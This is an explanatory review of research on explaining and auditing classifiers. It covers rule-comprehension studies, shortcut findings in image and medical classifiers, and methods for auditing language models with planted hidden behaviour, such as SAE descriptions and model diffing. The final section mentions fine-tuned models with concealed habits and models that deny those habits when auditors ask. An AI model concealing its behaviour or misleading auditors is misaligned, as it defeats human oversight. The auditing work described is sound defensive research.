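| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Tau | Tau after screening for "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
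| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |

In the 1,002 judgments, people showed a significant preference for longer rules on mushrooms and cities, and no preference on traffic and films. These results are enough to reject the common assumption that people always prefer shorter rules, but they are weak evidence that people prefer longer ones, particularly since the largest effect comes from only ten pairs.

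One possible explanation is that people misread "and". In a rule, each added condition narrows the set of cases, but in ordinary English "He invited friends and colleagues" describes a larger group than "He invited friends". Another is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 85% of people thought that Linda, described as a politically active philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

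To screen out people who misread "and", Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a new group extra test questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true at once, so anyone who understood the word would prefer the other rule. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, where the fall from 0.37 to 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. However, the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Those who passed may have been more careful readers in general, so the change for cities may not be entirely due to their understanding of "and".

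A third experiment showed people how many films each rule covered and how often it was right (its confidence). People now tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence (a tau of 0.24), but the number of films it covered had no significant effect. In one pair, "English-language films are bad" was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and "English-language films released in 2010 are bad" was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, the true rate for the second rule could easily be anywhere from 40% to 65%. Longer rules often have higher confidence and cover fewer cases, so printing both numbers next to a rule could make readers trust a long rule more than they should.

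Experts sometimes reject short explanations too. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that doctors in a study by Kononenko (1993) rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. The doctors preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which gave a weight to every attribute and separated the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it. The explanations also differed in layout and came from different models, so it's hard to know how much length mattered. A doctor could also have a good reason to distrust a diagnosis based on two or three facts, since it fails if one of them is wrong.

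Familiarity with the subject seems to affect whether people find larger or smaller models more comprehensible. In a study of 100 students by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), which Fürnkranz and colleagues also report, the students found larger models more comprehensible for data about labour contracts, which the researchers expected them to know about, and smaller models more comprehensible for data about contact lenses, which they knew less about.

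The results differ when researchers measure how well people use a model. Huysmans and others (2011) found that people using larger models gave fewer correct answers, took longer and were less confident. Piltaver and others (2016) also found that larger decision trees were harder to work with. These participants had to use the models, as an auditor does, whereas the doctors and students were stating a preference.

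### Reading a rule backwards

Readers may prefer an explanation, or answer a question correctly, without understanding whether a rule means "if A then B" or "if B then A". Kliegr and colleagues point out that people may find a rule plausible without understanding it correctly, and that misunderstanding is common. Confusing the two directions has different consequences for characteristic and discriminative explanations.

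One characteristic rule is that 98 of the 100 X-rays the model called diseased show adults. A reader who reverses this rule will expect the model to call 98% of adults' X-rays diseased, when the actual figure is 14%, and is likely to raise a false alarm about age. Reversing the rule about the tag does no harm, because 95% of the X-rays called diseased have the tag and the model calls 95% of tagged X-rays diseased.

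With a discriminative rule, an auditor is likely to miss a problem. The invented model calls an X-ray diseased if it shows a large lesion, or a small lesion and a tag. The rule "if there is a large lesion, the X-ray is diseased" is always true of this model. But a reader who also takes it to mean that every diseased X-ray has a large lesion will see no reason to look at the other 40, which the model would not call diseased without the tag.

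People also tend to test an idea on cases that fit it. Kliegr and colleagues describe a task from the psychologist Peter Wason in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The experimenter says only whether each sequence follows the rule. Someone who thinks the numbers must go up in twos may propose 3, 5, 7 and hear "yes", because the actual rule is only that the numbers increase. A sequence such as 1, 2, 10 would have exposed the mistake.

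An auditor can make the same mistake with the invented model that predicts "diseased" when an image has a lesion *or* a tag. Given the explanation "lesion means diseased", the auditor will naturally test more images with lesions, and all of them will confirm it. An auditor given a characteristic list that includes the tag at least has something else to vary.

### Wolves, snow and misleading words

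In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people notice a flaw in a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, one was a husky in snow that the classifier labeled a wolf, and one was a wolf without snow that it labeled a husky. The students then saw the same images with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had mattered to the prediction.

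| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it could have happened without LIME. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow, and all of them saw the images and answered the same questions twice. The researchers describe no comparison group that did this without explanations. They also included no classifier that ignored the background, so they could not count false alarms, and a student who blamed the background for every classifier would have been marked correct.

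Another experiment in the paper did include a better classifier for comparison. The researchers trained one text classifier on newsgroup posts and another on the same posts after removing many words that would not be useful elsewhere. The first was more accurate on the usual test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a separate set of texts about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers who knew something about religion saw explanations from both, at most six words for each of six documents, and said which would do better in the real world. They were good at identifying the second as the better classifier, even though it was less accurate on the usual test data.

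Participants did much better when the researchers chose documents whose explanations covered many different important words than when the documents were random. Both groups had the same word limit, so the improvement came from the variety of features rather than length. This seems to me the best evidence in these experiments for giving auditors a broad description of a model.

In a third experiment, workers read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice more with new people. Accuracy on the religious texts improved, and the work took less than 11 minutes per classifier. People removed an average of 200 words when the documents were chosen for coverage, compared with 157 when they were random. They largely agreed on which words to remove, as at least half of them had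 selected 174 of the 200.

So people without training in machine learning can find and repair flaws from short explanations. But words are easier to judge than heatmaps. Anyone who knows a little about religion can see when a word is unrelated to it, while a bright patch on a heatmap could mark a tag, a bone or nothing in particular.

### Heatmaps against similar examples

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with examples. The 320 online participants saw an image, the label a network had given it, and the network's confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heatmap methods marked the most prominent object in the image without using the network. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

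| Shown in addition | 1,000 everyday classes | 120 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Heatmap of the pixels that most support the label | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

For everyday classes, the similar images were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the prominent-object heatmap. The heatmaps did not differ significantly from each other, so people got no clear benefit from seeing what mattered to this particular network. A smaller group of 11 experts also found similar images more useful than Grad-CAM.

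With dog breeds, people were significantly worse at judging the network's labels when they saw the similar images or one of the heatmaps than when they saw no explanation. The network had mislabelled about two thirds of the images in the study, some because the researchers had subtly altered them to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about two thirds of the time, more often than the average in any of the dog groups. People evidently accepted many wrong labels. Three photographs of a similar-looking breed could easily make a wrong label look right to someone who doesn't know the breeds.

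When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind of image occurs in practice, heatmaps looked more useful for everyday classes. People who used them reached up to 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score and 80.8% for the network with a simple confidence threshold. For dogs, people still did worse than the network alone.

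The study tested whether people could spot wrong labels, which is a different task from finding a spurious feature. If a network labelled a wolf correctly because of the snow, a participant who accepted the label would be right, even if they never noticed that the network relied on the snow. Nguyen and colleagues also found that common automatic scores for heatmaps, which reward a map for marking the labelled object, correlated poorly with how well people did. Such a score would penalise a heatmap for marking the snow, even if the network relied on it.

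### Convincing explanations and missed flaws

Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. Plausibility is a reasonable goal for a model that works, but an accurate explanation of a flawed model should make people less likely to accept it, as happened when the students saw that the classifier was relying on snow. A developer who chose explanation methods by how convincing people found them would therefore tend to reject the ones that reveal flaws.

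Their example of rules about cities shows that a rule's plausibility has little to do with whether a model relies on it. All the rules predicted quality of living well. In an earlier study, people rated the rules "host city of the Olympic Summer Games means high" and "African capital means low" as plausible, but gave low ratings to a rule that combined the number of records made in a city with its number of companies. If a model relied on the rule about African capitals, an auditor should want to know whether it was judging cities by their continent, but many readers would accept the rule as common sense.

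The reaction of the doctors who rejected short trees suggests a better use for plausibility, since an expert who finds an accurate explanation implausible has a good reason to investigate the model. But the expert will notice a problem only if they know the subject well and the feature looks out of place. A hospital tag probably would look out of place, but age might not, because many diseases are more common in older people.

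A longer explanation can show the reader a feature that a short one leaves out, and the experiments with words suggest that people make good use of the extra variety. But it can also bury that feature among others, which fits the finding that people make more mistakes with larger models, or reassure the reader with sensible details. In one of the mushroom pairs, a reader who preferred the long rule about gills, stalk, ring and spores would have rejected the short rule that mentioned smell.

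To find out which effect is largest, researchers would have to give some people a characteristic explanation and others a discriminative explanation of the same models, some flawed and some clean, and count both misses and false alarms. None of these experiments did that. The 200-person study of dog classifiers included both normal and spurious models but didn't ask people what was wrong with them, and the study of planted triggers asked people to identify the flaw but included no clean model.

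## Audits of medical and general image classifiers

Auditors have also found shortcuts that nobody planted. Because they don't know these shortcuts in advance, they need a clue that makes them suspect a feature, and then a test of whether the model relies on it. Two of the best-known shortcuts in photographs appear in a fifth or less of the pictures in their class, so a list of the class's typical features would probably omit them, and a short rule could easily omit them too.

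### A tag on horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a neural network with a classifier that uses Fisher vectors, an older technique. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Both classifiers were trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, and both recognised horses well. To see why, the researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the model. Each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the pixels' shares add up to the score.

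The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model became much less confident, but the network's confidence hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

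Editing confirmed the suspicion raised by the attribution maps. The network was a useful control because its maps did not mark the tag, whereas in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, maps often marked a planted tag even for models that ignored it.

This tag is the reverse of the one in the invented X-ray data. In this dataset it appears almost only on horse images, but few horse images have it, so a characteristic list with a threshold of 0.9 would leave it out.

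Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which groups them:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which links similar items and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump between two neighbouring values means that the groups are well separated and worth a person's attention.

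SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures for the Fisher vector model. The heatmaps marked a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding scenery in another. The other two groups were pictures with the tag, one in portrait format and the other in landscape format.

A single heatmap is close to a discriminative explanation, but the groups together describe the class, because they show the different ways the classifier identifies a horse. Forming the groups doesn't require a frequency threshold, so a feature in a fifth of the pictures can have its own group. But like CEGA's rules, the groups can only contain what the local explanations marked. SpRAy also compares the locations of the bright areas in the heatmaps, not what those areas show, which is probably why the tag ended up in two groups. A shortcut whose position varies between images would be harder to find this way.

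SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had not relied on the tag. The network needs square inputs, so software pads the borders of non-square images, and the padding on aeroplane images is mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted this padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

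### Bird feeders, graffiti and flags

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for similar features in all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier choose the class when the object is absent.

Their method starts from the last hidden layer of a network, which has 2,048 activations. A class score is a weighted sum of these. For each training picture of a hummingbird, the researchers recorded how much each activation added to the hummingbird score. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these contributions vary most from picture to picture. The score of any image splits exactly into one term per direction:

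hummingbird score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

A term that is large in some hummingbird pictures and small in others indicates a subgroup of the class. For each of the 128 directions whose terms varied most, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise the term, much as in the searches for triggers. They kept the ten directions whose generated images the network classified as hummingbirds with the highest confidence.

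A person then looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the highest value of the term, and heatmaps for all six. They marked a direction as spurious if the generated image showed mainly something other than the class object, the training pictures consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 directions marked as spurious and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

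The training pictures are characteristic evidence because they show what a subgroup of the class has in common, and the generated image is discriminative evidence because it shows what raises the class score. For hummingbirds, one direction showed a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training pictures. An earlier method, used to build the Salient ImageNet dataset, missed the feeder. It examined the five neurons with the largest average contribution to the class, and these tended to show similar subgroups. The earlier method reported more spurious features overall (630 in 357 classes), but its criteria were looser.

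To confirm that a network relied on a feature, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million other photographs for ones that showed the feature without the object. Four networks classified feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, even when a bee was on the feeder and "bee" was an available class. They also classified graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas.

For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 such photographs each. They scored other networks by how well the probability of the class separates these photographs from real pictures of the class. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. The table gives average scores for ConvNeXt-L networks trained on different data. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes.

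| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 |

Some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, are separate classes in ImageNet-21k. A network trained on it has to tell hummingbirds from feeders, so the better scores may come partly from a wider contrast class in training. The larger number of images could also contribute.

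These scores don't measure how often such errors happen in practice, because the test included only photographs that at least two of four reference networks had already misclassified. Real photographs also differ in more than one feature, and many of those for "hummingbird" show red flowers rather than feeders. A more direct test of reliance is to remove the positive part of the spurious terms from the class score. This raised the test score of the network used for the search from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%.

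### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) were suspicious of these results because many of the groups had taken their positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

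*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes similar networks trained on two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from the figures of scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. The second combined 1,596 COVID-19 images with 96,270 negative ones, all from the same region of Spain. On new images from the same sources, the networks' AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was above 0.99 for both datasets. On images from the other dataset, it was 0.76 for one network and 0.70 for the other, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

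The drop suggested shortcuts but didn't identify them. For that, the researchers used two kinds of explanation.

The first was attribution maps, made with a version of integrated gradients that compares each X-ray with many real ones instead of a black image. These were X-rays without COVID-19, so the maps had an explicit contrast class. This also partly solves the missing-tag problem, because an empty corner can get a non-zero score if the comparison images have something there. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, where the disease is, but they also marked the letters labeling the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

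The second kind was images generated by a pair of networks, one trained to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Converting an image in one direction and back had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, different side markers and annotations, and brighter or darker borders. Unlike the maps, which showed only where to look, these images showed what the difference was.

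However, the generator learned from the data without using the classifiers, so its changes show how the two groups of X-rays differ rather than what either classifier learned about the classes. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new class, so at least some of the changes affected their output, but these could have been changes to the lungs, the markers or the borders.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested individual features. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-negative X-ray and a positive one. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, and the positive image's odds fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. In another test, moving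 a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

The audit also showed that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Even in images from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If either feature is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, made the stronger claim that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators". That seems overstated, since some of the maps marked the lungs.

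Later work has tried to find such problems in the data before anyone trains a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the classes in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, presents free software that checks large collections of X-rays and flags images for a person to review. These tools test whether a feature is associated with a class in the data, not whether a trained model relies on that feature.

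### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now start from a foundation model, which has learned general features from a large dataset, usually without labels for the task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that such a model can learn a shortcut before anyone trains a classifier on it.

One audit examined PubMedCLIP, which had learned from a large collection of X-rays. There was no class score to explain, so the audit explained why the model represents two images as similar, by dividing the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. This is a small-scale characteristic explanation, because it shows what the model treats as shared between two inputs. For pairs of COVID-19 images, the shared feature was text printed on the X-rays.

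A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's features had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 88.6%. It made no mistakes on negative images from the American collection in the first dataset above. The other source included people with and without COVID-19, and the classifier labeled 40% of the negative images from that source as positive. This error rate is consistent with a reliance on text, although those images could mislead a classifier in other ways.

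For ordinary photographs, the same kind of explanation suggested that CLIP, the general model that PubMedCLIP adapts, represents two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. In pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested reliance on the logo by adding it to every truck picture. The accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For fish, they kept only the pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. The logo test is better evidence of reliance because it changed one feature of the same pictures, whereas fish pictures with people may also differ from the rest in other ways.

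They also audited a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones. Heatmaps mostly marked the actual defects, with some importance spread over the background. Dividing the importance by spatial frequency showed that most of the background's share came from very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. An ordinary heatmap could not have revealed this shortcut, because it shows importance by location, not by level of detail.

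Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every anomaly detector it examined.

Newer tools, such as *UNBOX* and the image-editing agent that Li and colleagues built, automate more of the search.

### Generated images and physicians

Features such as texture or tint have no single location in an image, and sometimes only an expert can say what has changed in a medical image. Two audits from 2023 therefore showed generated images to physicians.

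In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues studied eight prediction tasks using photographs of the outside of the eye and the retina, and chest X-rays. For each task, they trained a classifier and then an image generator that had to preserve the classifier's outputs. The generator has many internal settings, each of which changes one aspect of an image, such as the width of a blood vessel. They varied one setting at a time and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. They discarded settings that raised the output for some images and lowered it for others, so the method could miss a feature whose effect depends on the rest of the image.

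The result is a list of changes for each class, so it combines a counterfactual explanation with a class-level summary. A panel of medical specialists, social scientists and engineers then interpreted the changes. Here are some of them:

| Prediction | Change that makes it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter blood vessels on the eye | Known sign |
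| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably a confounder |
| Poor control of blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research |
| Black race, from a chest X-ray | Smaller upper lungs | Probably a confounder |

Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the model's prediction that the patient was female. Someone looking only for medical signs might not have thought to check make-up. Lang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't establish causes. Eyeliner doesn't lower haemoglobin, but the classifier's output changed when the generator added eyeliner. If nothing else in the image changed, that is evidence that the classifier relies on eyeliner.

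The paper is inconsistent about one feature. Its results link an "abnormal" chest X-ray to darker, overexposed images, while its abstract and discussion link it to underexposure. An auditor would need to know which is right before testing the feature by adjusting the exposure of real X-rays.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps. The audit later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

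A generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against mistaking changes the generator makes to every image for differences that affect the classification. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

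The most frequent difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. Other differences within the lesion were the number of colours, irregular pigment networks and a blue-white veil. The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, grooves, brown spots and pinkness. Darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant predictions, most often for a classifier trained only on pictures of light skin. The generator could not separate skin tone from lighting, so DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which of the two affected the predictions.

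The researchers tested pinkness directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images. Making the images pinker lowered the malignancy estimate of one classifier, DeepDerm, by up to 0.17, but raised that of Scanoma, one of the apps. Both effects matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. Most other features were not tested this way, because no existing tool could reliably add, for example, a pigment network without changing anything else.

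A heatmap would probably not have revealed the pink tint, because the tint covers the whole image. A characteristic list might have included it if someone had thought to measure colour. In both audits, the experts only had to name the features the generator produced, so nobody needed to list concepts in advance.

### What published audits leave out

Published audits give a poor estimate of how often explanations miss a shortcut, because an audit that finds nothing is less likely to be published. The known misses, such as the aeroplane padding and the bird feeder, were found only because someone looked again. DeGrave notes that groups developing COVID-19 detectors had published only one to three attribution maps each, probably too few to reveal the problem. Nobody knows how many shortcuts these models contain, so auditors can't calculate a miss rate as they can with planted flaws.

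Researchers have also discovered flaws in classifiers without using explanations. DeGrave describes detectors of collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Researchers found this by comparing accuracy between groups of patients. Others photographed the same skin lesions before and after marking the skin with surgical ink, and found that a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe relied partly on the ink. This is a very direct test of reliance, but researchers have to suspect a specific feature before they can test for it.

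Auditors can also examine only the models they have access to. Developers of several other dermatology classifiers declined to share complete models with DeGrave and colleagues. If developers who expect problems are less willing to share, audits will miss the models that most need them.

Generated images can also mislead an audit by showing features of the generator or its training data instead of the classifier. The COVID-19 generator had no connection to the classifiers. In the dermatology audit, an earlier version of the technique could change features that didn't affect the classifier's output, so the researchers altered the training to prevent this. The dermatologists also had to exclude images with visible defects, such as marks resembling water droplets. Even a good generator can change two features together, as with skin tone and lighting, and then the classifier's reaction can't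 be attributed to either one alone.

A generator can also leave out an important feature. It learns what skin looks like from its training images, so it seldom draws a feature that few of them contain. DeGrave and colleagues give patches on the skin as an example of something their audit reveals little about.

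## Audits of language models with hidden behaviour

A language model doesn't have the fixed set of classes that explanations of an image classifier describe. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it generates a reply by selecting one token after another. Auditors can instead describe the texts that activate one small part of the model, or how the whole model behaves. They look for habits such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. These habits may appear only in certain conversations, and the model's replies may contain denials when an auditor asks about them.

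### Descriptions of neurons and SAE features

A neuron outputs one number, its activation, for each token the model reads. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each SAE feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as text about regulation.

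Most descriptions of a neuron start from the texts that activate it most strongly. A person or a language model reads these texts and writes down what they have in common. The description tends to be characteristic, because the writer doesn't check whether texts that leave the neuron inactive share the same features. A writer who also sees some of those texts has to name a difference, which makes the description discriminative.

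Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that researchers' many ways of scoring such descriptions nearly all compare two sets: the inputs that activate the neuron and the inputs that the description fits. Two of the scores are the measures that distinguish characteristic from discriminative rules:

- recall: P(description fits | neuron active), the characteristic measure
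- precision: P(neuron active | description fits), the discriminative measure

Suppose an SAE feature is active on 20 of 10,000 texts, and those 20 are the only texts about AI laws. The last column of the table gives the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of texts that both fit the description and activate the SAE feature, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Texts it fits | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | IoU |
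|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Act | 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Laws on AI | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Politics | 500 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The description "politics" is too broad but has the same recall as the correct description, while "the EU's AI Act" is too narrow but has the same precision. A common way to check a description is to show people the most strongly activating inputs and ask whether it fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only recall, so "politics" would get a perfect score.

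They then tested 18 measures on neurons from vision and language models. In one test, they took the correct description of a neuron and removed a random half of the inputs it fits. In the other, they added random inputs until it fitted about twice as many. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when they added inputs, and precision fell for only 46% of real neurons when they removed some.

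A measure that works well on all the inputs can fail on a sample. To save money, researchers often score a description on a mixture of strongly activating inputs and random ones. With 25 of each, correlation detected the added inputs for only 60% of neurons, compared with almost 100% on all the inputs. The table above suggests why. A sample of 25 random texts would contain, on average, only about one of the 480 political texts that leave the SAE feature inactive, and 29% of such samples would contain none.

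These errors matter in an audit because an overly general description can make unwanted behaviour look harmless. If an SAE feature is active only on recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong, the description "recipes" has perfect recall but wouldn't alert the auditor to the problem. Even with a correct description, to find out whether the model relies on the feature, the auditor has to strengthen or weaken it and see if the replies change.

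### Model diffing

Model diffing looks for differences between two language models, usually a base model and a version given further training (fine-tuning). Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on how language models work internally, defines it as analysing the two models' internal representations, though some later methods compare only their outputs. A diff is a discriminative explanation with the base model as its contrast class. It leaves out everything the models share, such as grammar and general knowledge, so it is much shorter than a full description. Like the comparisons used to find triggers, it also leaves out shared flaws, such as a habit of flattery that the base model already had.

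Several methods use SAE features to compare two models. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) fine-tunes an SAE for the original model to see how its features change. A crosscoder is a single SAE trained on both models at once, so that one list of features describes both. The OpenAI method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) begins by selecting the SAE features whose activations differ most between the models.

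A crosscoder can still miss what is new. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the list for SAE features that the models don't share. It found a relevant one in all ten models with planted changes, while three older variants succeeded on six, five and four. To count as a success, an SAE feature had to pass a steering test, which means adding it to the model's activations and observing how the model's output changes. The comparison therefore tested reliance as well as association.

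Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use no SAE at all:

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and average the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. Insert this average difference into a short prompt and record which tokens the model predicts.
3. Add the difference, suitably scaled, to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

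For a model trained on risky financial advice, the second step produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". In the third step, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced advice about high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent that could also ask both models up to five questions. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 planted models. The best agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also worked with a much more distant contrast class, the model before any chat training.

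The success rate probably overstates how well the method works, because the planted models had trained on one narrow subject. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the subject made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of the two, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale. Training a model to chat, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the outputs of the base model and the fine-tuned model. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists. The listing is discriminative, and the counting is characteristic because it keeps what is common among the differences. The resulting words were more relevant than those from Minder and colleagues' method at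 every tested dilution of the training data, up to two ordinary texts for each text about the fine-tuning subject.

A diff can also include incidental features of the training documents. Kocher and colleagues sorted the tokens for one model into groups. One group was about cakes and another about computer code, the two subjects of the fine-tuning. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings.

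### Comparing replies without looking inside

The simplest approach is to ask a language model to compare two models' replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to two models and had a language model describe the differences between each pair of replies. They then grouped and summarised these descriptions, and compared this approach with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find patterns more frequent in one model's replies.

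Each claimed difference was checked on 500 new prompts. Its frequency is the proportion of prompts for which a judge, itself a language model, saw more of the behaviour in one reply than in the other. Its accuracy is the proportion of those cases in which the reply with more of the behaviour came from the model named in the claim. The two methods, one using a language model and the other an SAE, scored about equally on both measures. The language model method gave more abstract descriptions, such as "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method identified the characters that draw a table.

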